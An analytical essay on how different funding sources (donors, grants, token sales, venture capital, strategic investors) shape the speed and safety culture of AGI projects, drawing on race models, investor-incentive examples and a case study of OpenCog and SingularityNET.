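# How Sources of Funding Shape the Pace and Safety Culture of AGI Projects

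## How AGI projects are paid for, and what each kind of backer can demand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to match or exceed people across most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and a number of smaller companies say they aim to build it, and some nonprofit and volunteer groups have said the same. There is no agreed test for it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the developers' own definitions. OpenAI's is based on economically valuable work and Google's on cognitive tasks. At least one funding contract has depended on how AGI is defined.

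The computing power needed to train the largest models costs more than a young organisation earns, so almost every AGI project has needed outside money. It has come from philanthropists, venture capital funds, large technology companies, rich founders, governments and buyers of digital tokens, and some projects have relied on volunteers and donated machines. Backers may be able to speed a project up or slow it down, and may care a lot or not at all about the risks of what it builds.

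A backer's influence comes partly from formal rights, such as shares, votes, vetoes and grant conditions, and partly from the company's dependence on it. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law review article on companies that try to put the public interest ahead of profit, Gad Weiss argues that dependence can matter as much as formal rights, and that the useful question is which backer or employee the company could least survive without. His argument is mostly theoretical, and he thinks two firms, OpenAI and Anthropic, are too few to generalise from, but the question applies to every kind of funding.

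### From donations to cloud contracts

Donors to a nonprofit receive no shares and no claim on its profits. They can attach conditions to a gift, and a large donor may get a seat on the board. After the gift is made, the main outside check on the nonprofit's purpose is the state attorney general, and Weiss cites work on nonprofit law that describes this enforcement as often weak. Donors can still choose whether to give again. OpenAI started as a donor-funded nonprofit in 2015, when its early supporters committed $1 billion. Such commitments are paid over years, if at all, and a project can usually do little to speed them up.

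A government agency that awards a grant takes no shares in the project. It sets the topic, asks for reports and can withhold the next instalment if the work strays. The money stops on a date set in the grant agreement, or when the legislature lets the programme lapse. In the United States, Congress has restored the main grants for research in small companies through 2031, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey of US venture deals. These grants can start a company or keep a research group going, but they are far too small to pay for training a frontier model. Some governments also offer free time on public supercomputers, which can be worth more to an AI project than cash.

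Volunteers give code, data and time. They have no contract, so their only leverage is the threat to leave, which is serious in a project with no paid staff. The company or university that donates the computing power has more leverage, since it can set terms of use and take the machines back when a paying customer wants them. Volunteer projects rarely go bankrupt, but they slow down as members take jobs and donors put their spare computing capacity to other uses.

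In a token sale, a project sells units of a digital currency it has created, often with the promise that holders can spend them on its future services. Buyers usually get no shares, no board seat and no claim if the project winds up, though some projects let holders vote on spending. But buyers can sell their tokens, and a project that keeps a reserve of its own has less to spend when the price falls, even long after the original sale. Venture investors are wary of token sales. *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the National Venture Capital Association's model charter for American startups, includes an optional ban on issuing tokens without board approval, and the parties can require that this include the approval of the investors' own directors.

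When a rich founder or a parent company funds an AGI project, that owner sets the pace, budget and safety rules and can change them quickly. No outside investor can veto these decisions or demand to see the accounts. The funding lasts as long as the owner stays interested and the founder's fortune or the parent's main business can support it.

A strategic investor is a company that invests to gain technology, customers or cloud sales as well as a financial return. In AI, these investors have mostly been Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Weiss cites PitchBook data for 2023 in which deals that included a corporate investor accounted for 89.7% of the money going into generative AI startups worldwide (counting the whole of each deal, including money from ordinary funds). He also cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, of which only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones.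 Strategic investors can offer computing power and training data along with cash, and they can ask for things that a fund has no use for, such as a licence to the technology, early access to it, or a promise to buy cloud services from the investor. A project can remain dependent on the investor after the contracted funding ends, because moving a large training programme to another supplier's data centres is slow and expensive.

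Under an unusual term of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so Microsoft's access would last only until OpenAI built AGI, a term with no settled meaning. Fletcher and Khan cite a report of leaked documents in which the two companies set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. They suggest that such a clause may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do. This is an inference from the deal's terms, and the companies may not have behaved that way.

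### Venture capital, step by step

Venture capital is money from funds that buy shares in young companies and need a few very large successes to pay for many failures. A fund's managers raise it from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, typically under an agreement that runs for about ten years and can be extended briefly. They buy shares in the early years and have to turn them into cash in the later ones through an exit, meaning a sale of the company or a stock market listing. According to PitchBook figures given by Weiss for US startups between 2011 and 2023, the average time from first venture money to exit was five to six years for sales and five to eight for listings. Venture capital is therefore a poor fit for a research project that needs fifteen years before it has anything to sell.

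A fund's size and return target also determine which companies are worth backing. Suppose a $500 million fund's investors expect three times their money back, or $1.5 billion, and the fund holds 15% of its best company at exit. For that company alone to return $1.5 billion, it must be worth $10 billion. A $300 million sale would bring in only $45 million, and the fund would need more than thirty of those. Fees and the managers' share of the profits push the real numbers higher. This pressure is greatest for large funds, which now control a larger share of the money. Funds of $500 million or more held 58.7% of uninvested venture capital, up from 39.9% a decade earlier, according to PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025).

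Funds pay in rounds, and a company has to show progress to get each one. Weiss treats this staging as one of the strongest controls investors have, particularly early on. If a startup's existing investors decline to put in more, it can look elsewhere, but their refusal discourages other investors. Investors can also raise their requirements while a company is still working to meet them. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) quotes the investment firm DataTribe as saying that a strong candidate for a Series A, the first big round after seed money, now needs about $3 million in annual recurring revenue, up from a rule of thumb of $1 million a few years ago. A lab with a long research agenda and no product would fail that test, unless investors waived it for a founder they believed in.

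Staged funding can let investors influence even a board that has no interest in profit. In an example from Weiss, such a board controls a startup and cares only about a product's net value to society. A safety feature would add 10 to that value, but the investor on whom the company depends threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless the product ships immediately without the feature.

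- If the product is worth −15 without the feature, the board refuses. It would have refused anyway, since the feature only brings the value up to −5.
- If the product is worth −5 without it, the board refuses again and the company closes, although with more time it would have shipped something worth 5.
- If the product is worth 5 without it, the board gives in, because 5 is better than nothing. Society loses the extra 10.

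The board in this story is honest and makes the best available choice each time. The story's weak point is its assumption that one investor can close the company. That is realistic for a small startup with a few months of cash, but much less so for a company that other investors are waiting to fund.

Investors also gain formal control through funding rounds. Typically, founders control the board at first, the fund leading each major round takes a seat, and investors may hold a majority by the late stages. Under the NVCA's model charter, the holders of preferred shares (the kind that investors buy) elect their own directors, and only they can remove those directors without cause. The company also needs their consent to sell itself, wind up, amend its charter, issue shares that rank equal to or above theirs, pay most dividends, or borrow beyond an agreed sum. The parties can bargain over each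 of these terms, but the template is widely used. Weiss cites a finding that 85% of the startup charters filed in 2022 followed it. A director elected by investors still owes duties to the company and all its shareholders, though an investor may generally vote its own shares in its own interest. None of the vetoes covers product releases, so an investor who wants a model released sooner has to use a board vote or its decision on further funding.

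Preferred shares also carry a liquidation preference, the right to a fixed sum from a sale before ordinary shareholders receive anything. In the simple form, that sum equals the original investment, and the investor takes the larger of that sum or a proportionate share of the sale price. Weiss calls this form the prominent market standard. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 20% of a company, which is later sold.

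| Sale price | 20% of the price | Investor takes | Everyone else takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $16 million | $80 million | nothing |
| $300 million | $60 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| $500 million | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $800 million |

In a $300 million sale, the investor takes its $100 million preference. Above $500 million, it does better by converting its preferred shares into ordinary ones and taking its 20%. Between $100 million and $500 million, it gets $100 million whatever the price, so it has little to gain from a small improvement in a company of modest value. This is one reason investors may favour pursuing a huge outcome quickly. Some investors negotiate a "participating" preference, which pays them twice. From the $300 million sale, they would get $100 million first and then 20% of the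 remaining $200 million, for a total of $140 million.

A stock market listing normally converts the preferred shares into ordinary ones, which ends the vetoes and the preference. But listings have been scarce. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) counts 18 US venture-backed companies that went public in the third quarter of 2026, against 992 private companies worth $1 billion or more. A fund in its ninth year that cannot sell its shares has reasons to be impatient that are unrelated to the company's research.

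### Where the venture money went in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have used this model on a very large scale. PitchBook-NVCA counted $412.7 billion of US venture investment in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 86% of it went to AI companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion in the first quarter, according to the PitchBook-NVCA figures in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026). Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. Those three rounds total $217 billion, or about 53% of the half-year total. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) also cites PitchBook and puts the two companies' share at over 60%, but it gives no breakdown, so "just over half" is the safer claim.

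Worldwide, OpenAI and Anthropic's share of venture funding is smaller, but still about a third. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a Russian newspaper report of figures from the research firm CB Insights, puts the total for the first three quarters at $698.3 billion, of which OpenAI took $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion.

Headline sums like these overstate the new cash. Investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion earlier, and PitchBook-NVCA notes that many of the largest rounds are paid in tranches, so investors can still stage their funding within a single round.

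It is less clear whether the investors or the company have more bargaining power. A fund that put $500 million into Anthropic at that round's valuation of $965 billion would own about 0.05% of it, too little for a board seat, and the company would have to reach roughly $2.9 trillion to triple the money. PitchBook-NVCA describes investors scrambling for shares in the most sought-after AI companies, and Weiss cites research showing that the supply of venture money affects the terms as well as the price. An ordinary fund's textbook threat to withhold the next round is therefore probably weak. The threat would be stronger coming from one of the few backers able to supply tens of billions of dollars or whole data centres, because a company that spends on this scale cannot go long without them.

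### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in its October 2025 restructuring. Elon Musk formed xAI under Nevada's version of this legal structure. The three companies have different reputations for caution, which suggests that the structure does little to determine how cautious a company is.

In Delaware, where most startups incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The legal test for this balancing is lenient, since a decision passes if it was informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment could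 have approved it. Ordinary company law applies in nearly every other respect, so investors can hold the same preferred shares, board seats and vetoes as in an ordinary corporation.

Companies adopt the form partly because they fear shareholders will sue directors who put safety first. Weiss thinks this fear is overblown. Directors of an ordinary corporation may already spend money on safety if they believe that accidents, lawsuits and bad publicity would cost shareholders more in the long run, and Delaware courts seldom second-guess directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. Investors can also agree in advance not to bring certain claims, and venture funds hardly ever sue founders because other founders would hear of it. He seems right, but the same leniency from the courts also protects a board that weighs safety and then chooses the faster release.

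Being a public benefit corporation could matter most when a company is sold, which is when investors' money is most at stake. When an ordinary Delaware company is about to be sold for cash, its directors must generally seek the best price for shareholders and set other interests aside. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with others, and the statute, as worded, makes no exception for a sale. Few court cases have tested any of this. OpenAI's earlier structure also capped investors' profits, and Anthropic has a trust that elects directors.

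### Checking pace and safety culture from outside

Pace here means how fast a project trains and releases more capable systems. Safety culture means the habits and authority that determine whether safety concerns change what a project builds or releases. Every developer claims a good safety culture, so comparing them requires signs that outsiders can check, though each of these signs can be misleading.

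The simplest sign of pace is the time between releases. The dates are public, but version numbers are partly marketing, and a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. A lab that releases nothing looks slow by this measure, however fast its internal work is. The time set aside for testing before a release is a better sign of how a developer trades speed against caution. Outsiders can sometimes work it out from the developer's technical reports or from independent testers who mention when they first got access. How much caution a week of testing shows depends on whether the model is a small update or has new abilities.

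The share of computing power and staff that goes to safety is a good indicator of a company's safety culture, but companies rarely report it. A promised share may never reach the safety team, and "safety" can cover both stopping a chatbot from being rude and keeping control of a powerful system. Published evaluations are easier to find. They are better evidence when they appear on release day rather than weeks later, include results that embarrass the company, and are run by outsiders. Many developers also publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Outsiders can compare the policy with what the company then does, and see whether the company rewrites the rules just before they would apply.

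When a company delays a release for safety reasons, that is strong evidence that it takes safety seriously, since delay costs money and gives rivals time. But a company can also blame safety for a delay that had another cause, and outsiders never learn of delays that aren't announced. Departures of safety staff are more informative when people give their reasons or several leave at a time, since one person may have left only for a better offer.

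The last sign is who can stop a release. This might be the chief executive, a safety committee, the board, a parent company, or a cloud supplier whose contract allows it. Charters and safety policies sometimes name the person or body. It also helps to know who appoints and can dismiss them, whether they see the test results before the launch date is set, and whether they have ever refused to approve a release.

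## What economic models predict about funding, speed and safety

Someone with the power to stop a release also needs a reason to stop it. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models of these reasons. The models leave out most of what goes on inside a company, but they suggest which features of a funding arrangement should strengthen or weaken the reasons to stop a release.

### A race between teams

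*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI, which it assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a randomly assigned level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk to everyone depends only on the winner's safety level. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

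A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on the enmity between them, *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The top of the range of possible abilities, *µ*, determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when it is small, a weak team can win by being reckless.

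Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level *s* slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

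*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

The results change when teams know more. These are the chances of disaster that the model's formulas give when *µ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any abilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
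| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how able they are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all the teams know how able each one is, the most able team always wins, but it gives up as much safety as it must to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so it is less safe when the race is close.

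Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging teams to merge is usually better.

This model has no investors, but funding could change most of its parameters. Venture money adds a team when it lets a few researchers leave a lab and start their own. A fund that owns shares in only one lab gets nothing if another wins, so its *e* is close to 1. A donor who mainly wants AI to go well should care much less who builds it, and so should a fund with shares in several rivals. Fundraising may also spread information, since a company that has to show investors progress every year or so will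 find it hard to keep its abilities secret.

The model's most pessimistic assumption is that every precaution slows development. In practice, some safety work also improves the product, and some takes very little time. The model also assumes a single race, after which nothing else matters. If AI companies compete over a long series of releases, a company that loses one round can recover in the next, so it has less reason to take risks.

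### When teams can agree to slow down

The race is a collective action problem, which means all the teams would be better off if they could trust each other to be careful. When two teams have *e* and *µ* both at 1 and no knowledge of anyone's ability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and the race is worth 0.25 to each team. If both took full precautions, there would be no disaster and the race would be worth 0.5 to each.

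Suppose the two teams promise each other full safety and one cheats. Under the model's assumptions, the cheat does best by lowering its safety level to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from a half to two thirds. The race's value to the cheat rises by only about 0.04, to 0.54, while its value to the honest team falls by about 0.17, to 0.33.

In this example, a small penalty would be enough to stop both teams from cheating, if cheating is visible. Outside safety checks are therefore valuable to the companies themselves, since each would lose more from a rival's cheating than it would gain from its own. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that breaks an agreement on one model can expect its rivals to do the same on the next. If the teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they don't need an agreement, since full safety is then each team's best choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest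 building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, which could lower enmity or make an agreement possible.

Cooperation gets harder if one side believes it is about to win for good, because that side then expects no later round in which anyone could punish it. Cooperation also gets harder with more companies, since a promise between two of them achieves little if a third ignores it.

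Companies may also have reasons to be careful whatever their rivals do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three: a good reputation attracts customers and staff, regulators may require some safety work, and some safety work makes the product more useful. Each lowers the net cost of precautions, which is fixed in the race model. How strong these incentives are depends partly on who funds the company. A company funded by a rich founder can ignore its reputation for longer than one that depends on sales and could lose customers.

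### Investors who lose less than society

In the race model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, and no team can leave the damage to others. Real investors can, because limited liability normally caps shareholders' losses at the money they put in. If a company causes damage far beyond what it owns, its victims or the public bear the rest.

Suppose a company can release a system now or spend longer on safety first. Releasing now has a 90% chance of success, which earns the investor 10. Delay raises the chance to 99%, but success then earns only 8, since customers have waited and rivals have had time to act. If the system fails, the investor loses 1 and society loses 200. For simplicity, society gains as much from success as the investor does.

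| | Value to the investor | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 |
| Delay | 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 1 = 7.91 | 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 200 = 5.92 |

The investor prefers speed and society prefers delay. Both estimate every probability correctly and differ only in how much they would lose from a failure.

The investor doesn't have to bear the whole 200 to prefer waiting too; a failure only has to cost it more than 12. A large technology company that owns an AI project might well lose that much, because an accident could drive away customers of its other products. A venture fund that has invested a small amount usually wouldn't lose that much. A court judgment could also make the investor prefer to wait if the investor had to pay it, but a judgment against a startup with no money left would not.

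Close rivals make the problem worse. If the investor's loss is 1, the investor will accept the delay only if success afterwards still pays at least 9. In a slow market, the payoff might stay above 9 after a few months of testing. When several companies are about to release similar systems, the same delay could easily reduce it below 9, and limited liability and the race would then both discourage the delay.

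### Capping returns can help or backfire

One response is to limit how much an investor can earn, as OpenAI did from 2019. If the investor in the example can earn at most 5, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4, and delaying is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1 = 4.94. The investor now prefers to delay, because it earns 5 from a success at either time and success is more likely after a delay.

The same cap can also discourage safety work. Suppose the company can either earn a guaranteed 5 now or do long-term safety research with an even chance of producing 20 or nothing. An investor without a cap prefers the research, which is worth 10 on average. An investor capped at 5 prefers the guaranteed 5, because the research would pay them 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 2.5 on average.

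Weiss, who makes this argument, compares capped investors to lenders, who tend to dislike risk because they suffer from a company's losses but don't share in its gains. In his example, two people each own half of a startup that they expect to sell for $100 million, and either can veto a new safety feature. The feature has an even chance of raising the price to $120 million, by avoiding lawsuits for instance, or lowering it to $90 million because it cost too much to develop. On average, the feature would raise the price by $5 million.

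An owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million gets nothing extra from the good outcome and loses $5 million in the bad one, for an average loss of $2.5 million. With a $5 million cap, the owner gets the same amount either way, so even slight concern for the public would be enough to win their support. A $500 million cap has no effect. A cap therefore gives the owner a reason to oppose the feature when it is close to what the owner already expects to earn.

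Both arguments seem right to me, but they apply to different kinds of safety work. A cap helps when more caution makes an ordinary success more likely, but hurts when the safety work is a gamble whose main reward is a much larger success. Pre-release testing seems closer to the first case and long-term research to the second, so a capped investor might support a month of extra testing but object to a five-year research programme.

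A cap on returns also has little effect on an investor who mainly wants something other than financial returns. Weiss notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly made deals in 2024 with Adept AI, Character.AI and Inflection respectively, in which they hired the startups' staff and licensed their technology without buying the companies. A corporation that mainly wants people and technology can get them without earning much on its shares. If it wants early access to the technology, it may press for speed however low the cap is.

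### Who pays for safety when companies build on someone else's model

Customers' money matters as well as investors', since a company with enough customers depends less on its backers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In his example, travel agencies use a chatbot, and if it gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency faces the complaints and the damage to its reputation.

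The economic model has four steps. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training for its AI model, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm then decides whether to do more safety training itself. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers. More safety training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every firm, though it may suit a firm's needs less well than training on that firm's own data.

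A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its competitors. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, for example, if five firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, a small cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry.

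More competition does not always mean more safety. Extra competitors reduce each firm's sales, which gives it less reason to invest in safety, and in some versions of the model total safety work falls. The level of safety work that maximizes the industry's profit is also a low standard, because it leaves out harm to the public that costs the firms nothing.

The provider has the opposite problem and invests too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every firm, but it earns money only from access fees, and the firms keep part of the benefit when they bargain. Suppose it charges subscriptions and has half the bargaining power, and its safety data loses value at a middling rate when the firms use it (an exponent of 0.5 in the model). As long as the firms also do safety training, the provider then chooses only a quarter of the level that would be best for industry profit. The firms might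 all be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately, so the provider doesn't receive that money. Its incentive grows with the number of customers, and with enough of them it may do all the safety training itself. It also invests more when it charges by subscription than by use.

Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, but that very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. His model covers only fairly small and frequent failures, such as toxic output and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. This limit matters for AGI projects because a travel agency will pay for a chatbot that avoids everyday failures, but has little reason to pay extra to make a global disaster slightly less likely. The model therefore doesn't contradict the race model, since a company could become better at preventing everyday failures while taking larger risks with its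 most powerful systems.

Published research gives this some support. Delaney and colleagues sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-nine percent were about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None was about risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or about keeping control of a model that may not share its developer's aims. But 24% were about understanding how models work internally, which has a less direct commercial benefit, so product incentives can't fully explain the companies' choice of topics. The companies may also have done work they didn't publish, and their priorities may have changed since.

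### Sharing code and models

The race model also implies that openness can make disaster more likely, because a leader that shares its methods loses time it could have spent on safety. When all the teams know each other's abilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If the leader is 0.6 ahead and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it publishes its methods and the runner-up closes half the gap, its safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

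Sharing could also make rivals trust each other more, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest it as one way to lower enmity. They also warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. If publication halved both the lead and the enmity in this example, the chance of disaster would stay at 40%. The net effect depends on whether competitors share their own work in return or only use what others publish.

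The main counterargument is that outsiders can test what they can see. In the race model a team chooses how safe to be, but real developers miss faults in their own systems and may have reasons not to look hard. Researchers who have an AI model's code and weights can find problems, check the developer's claims and try out fixes, which would add safety without the usual loss of speed. This works best for faults the developer can still correct. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and people who want to misuse the model can study it too.

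When the leading developer publishes its work, it helps everyone behind it catch up. A volunteer group that publishes a model well behind the best ones gives the leading companies little they don't already have, while outside researchers may gain a system they could not otherwise examine. The argument about lost leads therefore applies much more strongly to a frontier company than to a small open project, unless the small project's work helps a serious competitor catch up.

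### A simulation with four kinds of funder

None of these models compares funders directly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It simulates six AI developers, their customers, a regulator, the media and four types of funder across 40 simulated months. The venture capitalists favour developers with growing market shares and few safety incidents. Corporate investors favour those that are already large. Governments and foundations favour growth and low incident rates. Language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

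In the simulation's main experiment, Dave and colleagues vary how much of a benchmark (a standard test of AI models) the evaluator keeps secret. They keep the same four types of funder throughout, so the simulation doesn't show that funder type matters. They also tried removing parts of the simulation, but only removing safety incidents had an effect in a consistent direction. In the runs with fixed rules, governments and foundations use the same formula to choose between developers, so a difference between the two was very unlikely to appear.

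A proper test would have each type of funder supply all the money in turn, and compare how much the developers then spent on safety. The results would still partly reflect the assumptions built into the funders' formulas. For now, evidence on whether the source of money matters has to come from real projects.

### Predictions to test against real projects

Real projects differ in size, leadership and date as well as funding, so no single case can settle how funding affects speed and safety. But the models give some idea of what to look for.

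- If competition matters most, projects should shorten their testing when a close rival appears, whoever pays for them. A donor-funded lab and a venture-funded one in the same position should behave alike.
- Money that creates a new serious competitor should usually make the existing ones less careful. A merger should do the reverse.
- Backers who can lose only their stake should favour earlier releases than an owner whose other businesses would suffer from an accident.
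- Capped investors should press less for an enormous success, but they should also have less patience with uncertain research. A cap should make little difference to a corporation that mainly wants technology or cloud sales.
- Companies with many paying customers should work hardest on failures that those customers notice. Research on rarer and larger dangers should depend more on donors, governments, or founders who care about it for its own sake.
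- Open publication should cost the most safety when the publisher is ahead, and bring the most benefit when outsiders do test the system and the developer acts on what they find.

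## OpenCog and SingularityNET: volunteers first, then tokens

OpenCog is an open-source project that aims to build AGI. The American researcher Ben Goertzel started it in January 2008 with code from his company, Novamente LLC. For its first decade, it relied on volunteers, student programmes, small grants and contract work. In 2017, Goertzel raised $36 million for a related project, SingularityNET, by selling digital tokens.

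OpenCog's design centres on a database that stores knowledge as a network of linked concepts. Several programs work on this network together, including one that handles probabilistic reasoning, one that evolves small pieces of code to solve a task, and one that turns English sentences into links. Goertzel hopes that general intelligence will emerge from the combination. The leading AI companies instead trained very large neural networks on huge amounts of data.

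### Who paid for OpenCog

OpenCog's founding sponsors were Novamente and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Novamente mainly supplied staff and the institute supplied money, according to *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of the project's wiki in early 2009. From January 2008, the institute paid for a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time developer, Joel Pitt. That summer, Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a sister project through Summer of Code, its programme for open-source software. Thirty people came to a developers' workshop in October.

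The institute treated OpenCog as its own applied research. Google's *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the 2009 student programme, describes OpenCog as software for developing "safe and beneficial" AGI. The institute also made Goertzel its Director of Research, although he says OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After a change of leadership, the institute reduced its support and then decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel still credits the institute with getting the project started.

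LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, quotes a project statement that names Hanson Robotics, Hong Kong Polytechnic University (through government grants), the Proteus Foundation and the foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein as other backers. Because the code was public, it would remain available if a backer withdrew, but the developers that backer had been paying might have to find other work.

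### How the funding affected the pace

Student labour is cheap but available only for short periods. In *OpenCog and GSoC* (Google Open Source Blog, 2008), Goertzel said that the most successful students had split off "summer sized chunks" of the project. His favourite was Filip Maric's new method for parsing English sentences, which found the best parses faster than the old one. The method still needed a couple of months' work when the summer ended, and Maric went back to it in the autumn. Another student spent the summer moving Novamente's reasoning software into the open project and fixing design problems along the way. Two more worked on tools for biologists.

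A design like OpenCog's depends on its parts working together, which is hard to achieve with people who leave after three months. Each new group also takes time from the few developers who know the code. Contract work can keep those developers paid, but a client who wants a talking robot has no particular reason to pay for the rest of the design. Fundraising also took up Goertzel's time, and by 2010 he was doing very little programming.

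The target on the wiki for releasing the main framework was the second half of 2008, and developers published parts of it as they went. By 2009, OpenCog could control virtual dogs and humanoids that learned new behaviour by imitation and reinforcement. Hanson Robotics later used it in its humanoid robot Sophia, including in trials of Sophia as a meditation assistant. These were working demonstrations, but a long way from AGI. A later version of OpenCog's wiki has a long list of "immature and incomplete projects" for volunteers. Goertzel and his colleagues eventually began Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog with its own programming language, MeTTa.

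Goertzel's forecasts also slipped, though he made them conditional on effort. He titled a 2014 book *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a recent debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he forecast AGI for 2029.

Lack of money probably explains much of the unfinished code. It less clearly explains the absence of AGI, because the design may not have been good enough. The token sale later gave Goertzel far more money, and that didn't produce AGI either.

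### The safety case for building in the open

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out how a project like OpenCog could be safe. "Friendly" is a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, for advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can guarantee this, so they look for ways to improve the odds:

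1. Build a system that can learn ethics in several ways, including from past cases, empathy and explicit reasoning.
2. Teach it ethics in stages, as one would a child.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the "Global Brain", their name for the collective intelligence of connected people and computers.
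6. Help people with different values to reach agreement.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support each other.
8. Develop AGI software and theories of AGI ethics together.
9. Build advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

In their ninth proposal, Goertzel and Pitt argue for speed on safety grounds. They want serious work on AGI and its ethics to happen before computing infrastructure is so good that careless developers can rush ahead by brute force. This makes sense only if careful developers gain more from the early start than careless ones do, which is harder to arrange with open code because everyone gets it at once.

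Goertzel and Pitt prefer open development partly because they distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. Outsiders can also find faults in public code. A secret project is vulnerable to takeover, defectors and its own leaders' ambitions. They admit that terrorists could copy an open project and build something dangerous, but note that terrorist groups have so far made little use of dangerous technical knowledge that is public. They call their preference intuitive and don't claim to have proved it.

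Their argument about outside scrutiny holds only if outsiders actually examine the project, and OpenCog had too few developers even to finish its own code. On the other hand, the race model's objection to openness, that a leader who publishes gives up time it could spend on safety, hardly applied to a project so far from the lead.

They also think governments are unlikely to ban AGI. Before a dramatic breakthrough, nobody could legally distinguish AGI from ordinary useful software. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusion. After a breakthrough, some countries would continue developing AGI, and violations of a ban would be harder to detect than a nuclear test.

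OpenCog had put little of this into practice by 2012. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach game characters through conversation, example and reward. The characters' main drives at the time included energy, certainty and the company of others, and the developers had not chosen these drives specifically to promote friendliness. That was reasonable for video game characters, but it means OpenCog's record provides little evidence about whether the nine proposals work.

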